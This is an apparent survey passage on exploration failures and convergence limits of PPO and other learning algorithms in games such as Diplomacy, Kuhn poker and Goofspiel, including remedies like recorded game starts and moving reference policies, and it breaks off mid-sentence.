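Noise makes a learner's estimates unreliable for the actions it tries, and the learner has no estimate for actions it never tries. In a bigger game, the learner is more likely to leave an action untried if most of the added actions are bad.

Games don't have to grow that way. Suppose we fill a payoff table with random numbers and give one player two actions and the other a thousand. One of the thousand beats another against both of the opponent's actions with probability 1/4, so almost every action is dominated by another. Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021) show in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* that if we keep removing dominated actions until none remain, about $\ln n$ of the $n$ actions survive, or about 7 of the thousand. But if the opponent has $m$ actions, one action beats another against all of them with probability only $2^{-m}$. Once $m$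 is well above $\log_2 n$, which is about 10 here, almost every action survives. Zhou (2026) also proves in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* that when both players in a random zero-sum game have $n$ actions, each uses about half of them at equilibrium. With a thousand actions each, that is 500, give or take about 11.

In real games, by contrast, an action is often a combination of small choices that have to fit together. In Diplomacy, a board game about war in Europe, each player gives orders to all their units at once. A player may have 17 units with about 26 valid orders each, so there are often more than $10^{20}$ possible actions. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that only a tiny fraction of these are reasonable, since an order to support another unit often does nothing unless it matches the other orders exactly.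 The paper describes a position in which France would be strong except that exactly two Austrian actions dislodge a key unit. Choosing orders at random finds one of them about once in a million tries.

### Actions the learner never tries

PPO learns only from the actions in its batch. If an action has a probability of one in a million and the learner visits the position a thousand times per batch, the action will appear in about one batch in a thousand. The other batches contain no evidence in its favour, and training on them may lower its probability further as the network adjusts to other positions. This is the extreme case of the slowdown that Hennes and colleagues traced to the factor $\pi(a)$.

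In self-play, this failure can look like convergence to an equilibrium. If Austria never finds the two dislodging actions, France never learns to guard against them. Both policies may then stop changing, and neither player finds a profitable deviation during training, even though exploitability is high.

A learner can also stop taking an action that is useful only sometimes. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota 2, with PPO and self-play, and gradually gave it control over more of the game's actions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the agent might quickly learn never to take a new action, and so miss the few situations where it helped and fail to learn the parts of the game that depended on it.

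Discarding bad actions can also be slow when each becomes bad only after another has been discarded. Suppose a used car is worth 1,000, 500 or 0 dollars to buyers, who can't tell which. Buyers who offer more than the average of 500 lose money. Once they stop, owners of the best cars, who value them at 800, leave the market. The average value falls to 250, owners of the 500-dollar cars leave too, and eventually only worthless cars are for sale. *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2021) proves that a large family of standard algorithms, including versions of multiplicative weights, can need exponentially many rounds to complete such a sequence when players see only noisy payoffs for their own actions. These algorithms are slow because their running totals still include payoffs from before the other players changed. An algorithm that gradually reduces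 the weight of old payoffs needs only polynomially many rounds. The theorem doesn't cover PPO, although PPO's softmax scores also build up from old updates.

### Forfeits and long walks

Lanier and colleagues built their test games by adding the forfeits and grid walks to Kuhn poker and a four-card version of Goofspiel, in which two players with identical hands bid cards for a series of prizes.

Forfeiting ends the game and leaves the player one unit worse off than the worst ordinary result. In Kuhn poker the worst ordinary loss is two chips, so a player who forfeits loses three and the opponent wins three.

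Each decision then becomes a walk across an empty grid from a fixed starting place. Each ordinary action has its own square, and all these squares are equally far from the start. At every step the player can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. The time limit equals the distance to the action squares, so a single wasted step makes them all unreachable. Ending on an action's square selects that action, and ending anywhere else counts as a forfeit.

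Exploitability remains easy to compute because the players don't see or affect each other while walking. Only the probability of finishing on each square matters strategically. For Kuhn poker with ten-step walks on an 11-by-11 grid, a program can check the policy at all of the roughly 14,500 combinations of square, time and information state. This gives an equivalent strategy for the small game with forfeits, where the program can find exact best responses.

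A learner that starts with random moves will almost never complete a walk. There are $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences of ten moves, and only those in which every step leads toward the square succeed. If the square lies in a straight line from the start, there is one such sequence. If it lies five steps across and five up, there are 252, the most possible. The probability of reaching a given square is therefore at most

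$$\frac{252}{5^{10}}\approx\frac{1}{39{,}000}\quad\text{for ten steps},\qquad \frac{184{,}756}{5^{20}}\approx\frac{2}{10^9}\quad\text{for twenty}.$$

Lanier and colleagues trained for 16 million steps, which in Kuhn poker allows at most 1.6 million ten-step walks. Even with the best possible layout, a random walker would reach a given square about 41 times in the run. With twenty-step walks, only about one run in 650 would reach it.

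PPO also learns a limited amount from each lucky walk. Each batch had 1,024 steps, enough for about 100 ten-step walks, so a given square would turn up in at most about one batch in 380. The clipping range was 0.1, which removes the incentive to raise the probability of any move by more than 10% per batch. If the probabilities of all ten moves rise by that much, the player becomes only about 2.6 times as likely to repeat the path. Learning is even harder for the second player in Kuhn poker, who can't practise until the first player has completed a walk.

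The results match these odds. With the forfeit action alone, every method reached low exploitability in both games. With ten-step walks, ordinary self-play in Goofspiel stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6. With twenty steps, it stayed at about 6, which Lanier and colleagues describe as no meaningful learning. In Kuhn poker, ordinary self-play also fell further behind as the walks got longer. If both players always forfeit, exploitability equals the forfeit payment, because either player could collect it by completing a walk. This would explain a plateau.

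Poor tuning of the regularisation probably doesn't explain the failure. Lanier and colleagues tested PPO with an entropy bonus and PPO with a reference policy that follows the learner. For each game and distance, they tried 56 settings of the first and 200 of the second, and reported the best. They kept the batch size, clipping range and initial learning rate fixed, so other settings might have helped with ten-step walks. With twenty steps, random exploration has almost no chance of succeeding in a similar amount of training.

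### Exploring where it matters

In single-agent learning, a common remedy is to reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar situations. In a zero-sum game, this can send the players to situations that sensible opponents would never allow. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Loftin, Saha and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which one player picks a difficult task to attempt. For all but one of the tasks, the opponent can end the game at once with a tie, so learning to do them gains nothing. An optimistic learner may still practise all of these tasks, because it assumes that an untried outcome may be good for both players, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Loftin and colleagues instead have each player explore strategies that could still do well against the strongest opposing strategy found so far. They prove that their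 method is efficient for games without hidden information, and find that it can need much less data than the optimistic version.

Another option is to search for actions similar to ones that already work. DORA, the Diplomacy program of Bakhtin and colleagues, takes a promising set of orders, picks a place on the map and changes the orders of the units next to it. If the best result improves on the current candidates, DORA adds it to the list. This worked better than drawing whole sets of orders at random. The method depends on neighbouring units affecting each other and on having a decent action to start from, which an agent that always forfeits does not have.

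### Starting from recorded positions

Lanier and colleagues propose a remedy called data-augmented game starts, which begins some training games partway through. They recorded 1,000 games of each type, played by a scripted player that chose among the ordinary actions at random and walked straight to the right square. In training, a fraction $\beta$ of the games start from a random position in these recordings, with the full game state restored, including the hidden cards, and the rest start normally.

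Even a player that moves at random will reach a target square one time in five if it starts one step away. Once the learner can manage that last step, it can learn from positions two steps away, and so on back to the start. It doesn't copy the recorded moves, so the recordings need to contain only positions, and the player who made them can be a poor strategist.

With recorded starts, PPO kept converging in both games, even with twenty-step walks. In Goofspiel, starting every game from a recording worked better than starting half of them that way, probably because the normal starts mostly ended in forfeits, from which PPO learned little. But the test was fairly easy because the scripted player chose every ordinary action equally often, so the recordings covered all the options. Recordings of people may leave out good moves that people don't make, such as an unusual bluff.

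Recorded starts can also change the equilibrium. Lanier and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column without seeing the row. Player 1's payoffs are

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-10\end{pmatrix}.$$

At equilibrium, both players choose their first action with probability 11/13, or about 85%. In the recordings, half the positions are at the beginning of the game and half are at player 2's decision, after the scripted player has picked each row equally often. When games start at player 2's decision, player 2 earns an average of 4.5 with the second column and 0 with the first. Player 2 can't tell which kind of start a game had, so it must play the same way in both. If every game starts from a recording, the second column is better overall whatever player 1 does, and player 1's best response is always to choose the first row. In the original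 game, player 2 could then gain 2 by switching columns, so the exploitability is 1. The trained agents ended up above 0.7. If only half the games start from recordings, player 1 would choose the first row about 96% of the time, which gives an exploitability of about 0.12.

To limit this bias, Lanier and colleagues add a flag to each player's observation that shows whether the game began normally or from a recording. In theory, this separates training into two games, and an equilibrium of the combination includes an equilibrium of the original. They set the flag to "normal" at test time. In practice, the network uses the same weights for both settings, so the separation isn't perfect, but sharing weights also lets the learner use walking skills from the recorded starts in normal games. With twenty-step walks in the two-row game, ordinary self-play remained highly exploitable, and recorded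 starts alone led to the wrong equilibrium. Using the flag and splitting games evenly between normal and recorded starts avoided most of both problems.

The flag can't help if every game starts from a recording, because the learner then has no experience with the normal setting. But in Kuhn poker and Goofspiel, Lanier and colleagues saw little bias even when every game started that way, although the scripted player bet the jack as often as the king.

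Similarly, OpenAI Five's developers randomised the health of Roshan, a powerful monster, during training so that the agents would sometimes find it weak enough to kill. The agents' observations included information about this randomisation. Chess programs can start training games from recorded positions with less risk, because both players see the whole position, so the best move doesn't depend on guessing what the opponent holds. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), half the training games start from archived positions, chosen because the game is still undecided and the program has a plausible move it hasn't tried.

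### The trouble with an entropy bonus

Even when a learner can find the good actions, an entropy bonus may make it keep playing bad ones, because the bonus pulls its strategy toward uniform play. Suppose the bonus leaves a 5% chance of a wrong move at each step. If forfeiting is a single action, the player forfeits 5% of the time. If the player must instead complete a walk with no time to spare, any wrong move forfeits, so the player forfeits about 40% of the time over ten steps and 64% over twenty. A weaker bonus would reduce these mistakes, but if it is too weak, nothing keeps the players mixing their good actions.

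The usual compromise is annealing, which starts with a strong bonus and reduces it during training. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) show in *EMAgnet* how this can fail. They trained PPO on a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, where each action required a four-step walk. While the bonus was strong, the policy kept forfeiting instead of completing the walks. By the time the bonus was weak enough for the policy to complete them, it was too weak to maintain a mixture, and the policy settled near a single action. This happened both when the bonus fell linearly and when it followed a power law, falling quickly at first and then more slowly.

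### A reference policy that follows the learner

EMAgnet replaces the uniform reference policy with a moving average of the learner's own past. It keeps a second copy of the network, with weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, and after each PPO update moves them a small fraction $\tau$ of the way toward the current weights $\theta$. It then penalises the policy for departing from this copy:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow(1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+\tau\,\theta,\qquad \text{penalty}=\lambda\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}.$$

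The reference policy averages the learner over roughly the last $1/\tau$ updates. When the learner stops forfeiting, the reference policy gradually stops too, and the penalty no longer encourages forfeiting. An action the learner dropped recently, such as rock during a cycle, is still in the reference policy. The penalty grows without limit as the learner's probability of playing such an action approaches zero, which keeps the action in use. The strength $\lambda$ can therefore stay constant throughout training. Averaging weights can work here, as in VRPO, because the weights all come from one run.

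Maidment and colleagues tested three games, each in three versions: the standard form, one with a forfeit action, and one with walks. For each method and game, they ran each of 700 settings three times, then ran the best setting 24 times. The table gives the average exploitability at the end of training. It lists EMAgnet's current policy and its averaged reference policy separately because either can be used to play.

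| Game | Entropy bonus, linear | Entropy bonus, power law | EMAgnet, current | EMAgnet, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| with forfeit | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| with walks | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| with forfeit | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| with walks | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
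| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| with forfeit | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| with walks | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

One of EMAgnet's two policies did best in every game except standard rock-paper-scissors, where the differences weren't statistically significant. EMAgnet also learned faster. In rock-paper-scissors with walks, it converged within 2 million steps, while PPO with the linear schedule made no progress for about 7 million.

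The dominated-strategies explanation fits rock-paper-scissors best. EMAgnet had no advantage in the standard game, but its averaged policy was 41% less exploitable than the better entropy method when a forfeit action was added, and 51% less when walks were added. The explanation fits the other two games less well. In Goofspiel, adding a forfeit action didn't hurt the entropy methods, and EMAgnet's lead shrank. EMAgnet also did better in Goofspiel and Kuhn poker without any added bad actions. Kuhn poker already has some, such as folding a king, but the moving reference may also help for other reasons.

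The averaging rate matters too. In the Coin Game, Savcı tested a similar running-average reference in 40 runs at each of several rates. At rates of 0.01 and 0.02, no runs collapsed into an easily exploited policy. At 0.005 a quarter did, and at 0.00125 three-quarters did, because the reference lagged too far behind and pulled the learner toward outdated play. Maidment and colleagues tuned $\tau$ separately for each game, so their results don't show how well EMAgnet works with an untuned rate.

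Their walks were also only four or five steps long. With four steps, a random walker can reach a given square as often as once in 104 tries, and with five, once in 312. These games therefore test whether a learner can stop playing bad strategies more than whether it can find good ones. Lanier and colleagues used the same moving reference with walks of ten and twenty steps, and without recorded starts this method fell behind, as PPO with an entropy bonus did. The reference is an average of past policies, so it can't preserve a walk that none of them completed.

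## Limits that no tuning removes

In most of the failures described so far, a different or better-tuned learner did better. But theorists have also proved limits that hold for whole classes of algorithms. Nearly all are worst-case results, which construct a game where the algorithms fail but don't show how common such games are. Several of the strongest also rely on assumptions that two-player zero-sum games don't meet.

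### The cost of computing an equilibrium

Suppose that in a two-player zero-sum game the first player earns $u(a,b)$ when the players choose actions $a$ and $b$. The first player can find an equilibrium strategy by choosing probabilities $p(a)$ and a number $v$ that

$$\text{maximise } v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a p(a)\,u(a,b)\ge v\ \text{ for every opponent action } b.$$

Standard algorithms solve this linear program in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. The method works because the opponent gains whatever the player loses, so preparing for the worst case is the same as preparing for a sensible opponent.

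Garrido-Merchán describes a version of the program for games with several decisions and perfect recall. Its size grows only linearly with the game tree, but the tree can be exponentially larger than the rules that generate it. The rules of no-limit hold'em fit on a few pages, but its tree is far too large to store, so a guarantee of polynomial time in the size of the tree does not help in practice.

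In general-sum games, choosing the strategy with the best worst-case payoff no longer gives an equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, but finding one is PPAD-complete, even with two players.

PPAD is the class of search problems that an efficient procedure can translate into the following problem. A huge collection of points is joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out, so the points form separate paths and loops. We know one point where a path starts. That path must also end somewhere, and the task is to find an end. A short program gives the neighbours of any point, but if the points have 100-bit labels, there are about $10^{30}$ of them, and the path may pass through a large share of them. A PPAD-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms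 for all the others.

The Lemke–Howson algorithm, from 1964, finds an equilibrium of a two-player game by following a path from a known starting point, and in some games the path is exponentially long. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P and NP are different, because if they were equal, PPAD problems such as this one could be solved in polynomial time.

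Adding a third player removes the computational advantage of zero-sum games. Any two-player general-sum game becomes zero-sum if we add a player who makes no decisions and pays whatever the other two earn in total. The equilibria stay the same, so three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard to solve as two-player general-sum ones. Polymatrix games whose payoffs sum to zero are an exception. Garrido-Merchán notes that their equilibria remain computable in polynomial time with any number of players.

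The hardness proofs show that no method, including policy gradients with any choice of hyperparameters, can efficiently solve every general-sum game. The proofs use games built to encode other difficult problems, so they don't imply that a typical game is hard. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, can be solved in seconds.

### Games with many states

One way around the problem is to accept a weaker kind of equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the players' actions are drawn from a joint distribution, and no player can gain by committing to a fixed action before the draw. In a one-shot game, a linear program can find such an equilibrium. If every player's regret per round goes to zero, their average joint play also approaches one.

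This escape is only partly available in Markov games, where the players' actions determine both their rewards and the next state, and everyone sees the state. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) studied stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. They proved that it is PPAD-hard to find a joint stationary policy that is even approximately a coarse correlated equilibrium from every state. This holds with only two players and with the discount factor and allowed error fixed as constants. If players only have to be unable to gain by deviating on average over the starting states, the hardness proof needs a further unproven conjecture about PPAD.

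Their games are turn-based, so only one player acts in each state and a mediator has nothing to correlate. The weaker equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that the difficulty extends beyond turn-based games. In its games, only one player controls the movement between states, but both affect the rewards, so correlation is possible. Finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is still PPAD-complete, even with two actions per player and a fixed discount factor.

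The hardness result depends on the restriction to stationary policies. If policies may depend on the step number, a program that knows the game can solve the last step first and work backwards, finding a coarse correlated equilibrium at each state. Daskalakis and colleagues also give a learning algorithm for such policies, and the data it needs grows only linearly with the number of players. A PPO agent that observes the step number also has a non-stationary policy, but the learning algorithm requires all players to share random numbers, and independent PPO agents randomise separately.

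Two-player zero-sum Markov games are much easier. An algorithm can start with a guess for each state's value and repeatedly improve the guesses by solving a small linear program for each state. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, about 460 sweeps are enough to reduce this error to 1% of its initial size, however many states there are.

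### Learning independently in Markov games

Independent learners probably can't avoid the difficulty in general by never settling on one policy. In one-shot games, simple algorithms keep each player's regret per round shrinking without any communication. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees the same in general-sum Markov games unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time. This holds even if the algorithm knows the whole game or a central program controls every player, as long as the players randomise separately in each episode.

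The proof shows that such an algorithm would find Nash equilibria. Foster and colleagues start with a hard one-shot game and build a Markov game in which the players repeat it many times per episode. A learning run produces a list of joint policies, one per episode. A player who wants to deviate can watch the others' early moves in an episode, learn to predict which policy on the list they are using, and respond to it for the rest of the episode. If even this deviation gains almost nothing, some policy on the list must contain play close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

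With two players, the theorem covers policies that depend only on the current state. With three, it also covers policies that depend on the whole history, assuming that randomised algorithms can't solve PPAD problems quickly either. A separate result, which needs no such assumption, shows that if the players don't know the game, the number of episodes any algorithm needs can grow exponentially with the number of players, even with unlimited computing power. This second bound is not an obstacle when the number of players is small and fixed, because the learners can then estimate the whole game from samples.

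These theorems cover independent PPO, whose agents also randomise separately. They limit what it can guarantee across all general-sum games, but don't imply that it will fail in a particular game. They don't apply to two-player zero-sum Markov games, where an efficient program can compute equilibrium policies and have both players use them from the start.

### Learners who don't know each other's payoffs

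Other results concern whether learners can reach an equilibrium at all, regardless of computing time. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategy and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Policy gradients are uncoupled because each player follows the gradient of their own payoff.

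Their simplest example has three players in a circle, each with two actions. Each player earns 1 by choosing a different action from the next player and 0 otherwise. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose each action with probability 1/2. No uncoupled rule can always lead to equilibrium both in this game and in games with slightly different payoffs. The argument has four steps and starts by supposing that such a rule exists.

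1. Let player 1 choose the first action 51% of the time while the others mix evenly. This isn't an equilibrium, because player 3, who wants to differ from player 1, now prefers the second action.
2. Change the game so that player 3 earns about 1.04 instead of 1 for differing from player 1 with the first action. Player 3 is now indifferent, and the strategies in step 1 are the only equilibrium. The rule must leave them alone, so player 1 doesn't move.
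3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and player 1 can't see the change in player 3's. Player 1 therefore doesn't move in the original game either.
4. The same holds for the other players and for other small shifts, so no player's own deviation from the equilibrium produces any pull back toward it.

A small cloud of starting points near the equilibrium shrinks in volume at a rate set by the players' combined pull on their own strategies. Here that rate is zero, so the cloud can't contract to the equilibrium. The replicator dynamics similarly preserve volume in zero-sum games, but Hart and Mas-Colell's argument applies whether or not players try to raise their payoffs. It assumes that the learning rule is smooth, deterministic and memoryless, and that the equilibrium attracts nearby strategies exponentially fast.

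Hart and Mas-Colell note that two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because players who know their own payoffs also know their opponent's. The circling in matching pennies is therefore a weakness of plain gradient steps that another uncoupled rule can avoid.

Randomness and memory also change the result. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) gives an uncoupled rule that always finds a deterministic equilibrium if there is one. A player repeats their last action if everyone made the same choices in the last two rounds and that action was a best response. Otherwise, the player picks an action uniformly at random. Remembering only one round would not be enough in some games.

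This rule is in effect an exhaustive search. To stop at an equilibrium, the players usually have to hit it by chance twice in a row. With ten players, five actions each and a single equilibrium, that takes about $10^{14}$ rounds. Similar rules with longer memories come close to a mixed equilibrium, but they also rely on random search.

### Equilibria that form a loop

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) covers even players who know everything about the game. It allows any deterministic, continuous rule that moves the players from one pair of strategies to the next and leaves them in place at every equilibrium. Its counterexample has three actions per player. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

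| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria, and mixed equilibria connect them in a closed loop. From row 1 and column 1, the row player can shift probability to row 3 without losing anything, and every mixture along the way is an equilibrium. The column player can then shift to column 2 in the same way, and so on through all six cells and back to the start.

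Milionis and colleagues count a learning rule as convergent only if some continuous measure of distance always decreases while play is out of equilibrium and is constant along each connected set of equilibria. In a game whose equilibria form a loop, such a rule would squeeze the set of all strategy pairs into a thin ring around the loop. This is impossible because the full set has no hole, and a continuous motion can't create the one in the ring.

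This definition of convergence requires more than reaching an equilibrium from every starting point. Milionis and colleagues compare their game to a disc whose rim is the set of equilibria. If every point inside the disc drifts upward until it reaches the rim, every starting point ends at an equilibrium. The rule still doesn't count as convergent, because a tiny push inward from the bottom of the rim sends the players to the top, and a series of tiny pushes can bring them back down the rim to start again. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, note that a rule which heads for one chosen equilibrium reaches an equilibrium from every start in every game. The theorem therefore rules out stable convergence to the whole set of equilibria, but doesn't prove that some players will never reach one.

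The loop also depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost no game has. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, extends the result to approximate equilibria and to a range of games around the example, so it no longer needs exact ties. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the extended result holds for errors up to about 0.09. However, it requires the rule to converge to the complete set of approximate equilibria, which is more than a learner needs to do.

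For games without such ties, heading straight for a chosen equilibrium meets the strict definition. But the players must first find that equilibrium, which is the PPAD problem again. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if a rule converges in every game and each of its steps takes polynomial time, then PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, even if the rule needs exponentially many steps. They prove this for rules that head straight for an equilibrium. One step of such a rule gives a line that contains the equilibrium, and they show how to find an equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time. The general conjecture remains open.

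These theorems don't directly cover PPO, because its sampled updates are random. The obstruction can't occur in two-player zero-sum games, because any mixture of two equilibrium strategies for a player is also an equilibrium strategy, so the set of equilibria has no hole.

### How slow convergence can be

Even a learner that does converge may take too long. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, prove this for a single agent that knows its gradients exactly. For some environments with $|\mathcal S|$ states, step size $\eta$ and discount factor $\gamma$, softmax policy gradient needs at least

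$$\frac1\eta\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\,\Omega(1/(1-\gamma))}}$$

steps. The $\Omega$ stands for at least some constant times $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. Doubling this horizon squares the exponent of $|\mathcal S|$. With 100 states, if the exponent were 4 at one horizon, the bound would be $10^8/\eta$ steps, and at twice the horizon it would be $10^{32}/\eta$.

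Such delays can arise partly because the update contains the factor $\pi(a)$. An action may look bad until the agent has learned what to do after it. Suppose there are two actions and the better one seems to earn one unit less for $54/\eta$ steps. Its probability falls from 50% to 1%. Once the payoffs reverse, it takes another $54/\eta$ steps to return to 50%. In a chain of decisions, each delay can prolong the next.

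Li and colleagues' bound applies even when the agent starts from a reasonable policy and the starting states make exploration easy. A game against a fixed opponent is a single-agent problem, so the same slowness can affect a learner that is only trying to find a best response. But the bound concerns specially built environments and the plain softmax update, so it limits plain policy gradient more than the methods people use in practice. Li and colleagues see it as a reason to change the update or add regularisation.

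Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, study optimistic multiplicative weights, which does converge in the last iterate in two-player zero-sum games. They prove that its speed can't depend only on the number of actions. The row player in their example pays the column player

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12+\delta&\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

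At equilibrium with $\delta=0.01$, the row player chooses the first row about 99% of the time, and the column player chooses the first column about 49.5% of the time.

Starting from even mixing, the column player moves toward the second column, and the row player responds by choosing the first row almost always. The column player can now gain at most $\delta$ a round by moving back, so the return takes on the order of $1/\delta$ rounds. Meanwhile, the row player's running total increasingly favours the first row. When the column player passes the equilibrium, the second row becomes better, but the row player needs on the order of $1/\delta$ more rounds to cancel the old total. The column player overshoots during this delay, and exploitability returns to a level that doesn't shrink with $\delta$. In a simulation with $\delta=0.01$, the row player's probability of choosing the second row fell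 below $e^{-50}$, and the experimenters needed 1,000 digits of precision to track it.

Optimistic gradient steps, which adjust probabilities directly and forget faster, don't have this problem. Cai and colleagues extend the slow example to any even number of actions by copying the existing ones. The difficulty comes from an equilibrium probability close to zero, which can occur with only two actions. Their theorem assumes a fixed step size, though they expect decreasing step sizes to fail as well.

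Learners who see less converge more slowly still. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, consider players who see only the payoff of the action they took, and not what their opponent did. They use two-action games in which the row player loses a unit with probability

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23-\varepsilon&\tfrac13+\varepsilon\\[2pt]\tfrac13&\tfrac23\end{pmatrix}.$$

The column player should mix evenly whatever the small number $\varepsilon$ is, but the row player's best mix depends on whether $\varepsilon$ is positive or negative. When the column player mixes evenly, both rows lose exactly half the time for every $\varepsilon$. The row player can therefore learn less about $\varepsilon$ as the column player nears equilibrium, and nothing once the column player reaches it.

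If the column player is a distance $d$ from even mixing, each round gives the row player information proportional to $(d\varepsilon)^2$, and the row player needs this information to add up to about 1. A column player who explores freely can keep $d$ large, so $T$ rounds are enough to detect an $\varepsilon$ of about $T^{-1/2}$. But if both players must stay within about $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium throughout, each round provides only about $\varepsilon^4$, and the smallest detectable $\varepsilon$ rises to about $T^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, reaching an exploitability of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds in the first case and 100 million in the second.

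The $T^{-1/4}$ rate applies to the root-mean-square error. For the average error, occasional rounds of strong exploration improve the best possible rate to $T^{-1/3}$. Fiegel and colleagues give algorithms that match these limits up to logarithmic factors. The table compares the rates for two-player zero-sum games with one decision per player.

| Method | Policy | Exploitability after $T$ rounds | Effect of adding actions |
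|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Average | $T^{-1/2}$ | At most logarithmic |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Average | $T^{-1}$ | At most logarithmic |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Last | No bound from size and $T$ alone | Slow with only two actions |
| Optimistic gradient | Last | $T^{-1/2}$ | Polynomial |
| Best methods that see only their own payoffs | Average | $T^{-1/2}$ | Polynomial |
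| Best methods that see only their own payoffs | Last | $T^{-1/4}$ | Limit holds with only two actions |

The first four rows assume that players learn what every action would have earned. The difference between logarithmic and polynomial growth in the number of actions matters greatly if each complete plan for a longer game counts as one action, because a player with $k$ information states and two actions at each has $2^k$ plans. The logarithm of this number grows linearly in $k$, while a polynomial in it grows exponentially. This is one reason practical algorithms update each information state separately.

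The limit for players who see only their own payoffs is easier to avoid in self-play. Fiegel and colleagues note that a player who also saw the opponent's actions could estimate the payoff table and restore the $T^{-1/2}$ rate. A training program that runs both players has access to both players' actions, but fully independent PPO agents may not.

### A bad case for double oracle

Like policy gradient methods, double oracle has an exponential worst case. It keeps a pool of strategies and adds best responses to it. It must finish because a finite game has finitely many deterministic strategies, but *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows that it may have to go through a large share of them first.

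In the paper's main example, two players each pick a whole number from 0 to $2^k-1$. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick the highest number. If the largest number in double oracle's pool is 500, no best response exceeds 501, because any higher number gives up the chance of the extra point. The pool's maximum therefore rises by at most one per iteration. From a random start, double oracle needs a number of iterations proportional to $2^k$ on average, even to get reasonably close to equilibrium. With $k=20$, it needs hundreds of thousands.

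The players can enter their numbers one binary digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits, so the game can be described with only about $k$ states. But each player has $2^k-1$ information states, because players know their own earlier digits. Zhang and Sandholm also prove an exponential bound for zero-sum games whose whole tree is small and visible to both players. That bound assumes the worst possible starting strategies and the worst choice whenever several equilibria or best responses are available.

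A policy gradient method that sets one digit at a time would probably learn the number game easily. Against an opponent who chooses every digit at random, starting with a 1 gains about half a point on average and starting with a 0 loses about half a point, so the first update already moves the policy toward starting with a 1.

Zhang and Sandholm report that, in practice, double oracle often needs only tens or hundreds of iterations to find strong strategies, even in games too large to enumerate. Some variants combine parts of the strategies in the pool instead of treating each strategy as a single unit. These variants are guaranteed to finish in a number of iterations polynomial in the size of the game tree.

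## How regularisation restores convergence

In matching pennies, plain gradient steps circle outward because they run at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium. A regularisation penalty can supply the missing inward component. Suppose each player loses $a/2$ times the square of their own distance from an even mix. The matcher's gradient becomes $4y-ax$ and the opponent's becomes $-4x-ay$, so a simultaneous step of size $h$ gives

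$$x_{\text{new}}=(1-ha)x+4hy,\qquad y_{\text{new}}=(1-ha)y-4hx.$$

The cross terms cancel as before, and

$$x_{\text{new}}^2+y_{\text{new}}^2=\big[(1-ha)^2+16h^2\big](x^2+y^2).$$

At $h=0.05$, a pull of strength $a=0.5$ makes the factor 0.991, so the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5% a step, or 14% a lap. With $a=0.2$ the factor is 1.020, and the distance still grows by 1% a step, half as fast as with no pull.

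Larger steps need a stronger pull, because the outward drift grows with $h^2$ and the inward pull only with $h$. The orbit starts to shrink when $a$ exceeds

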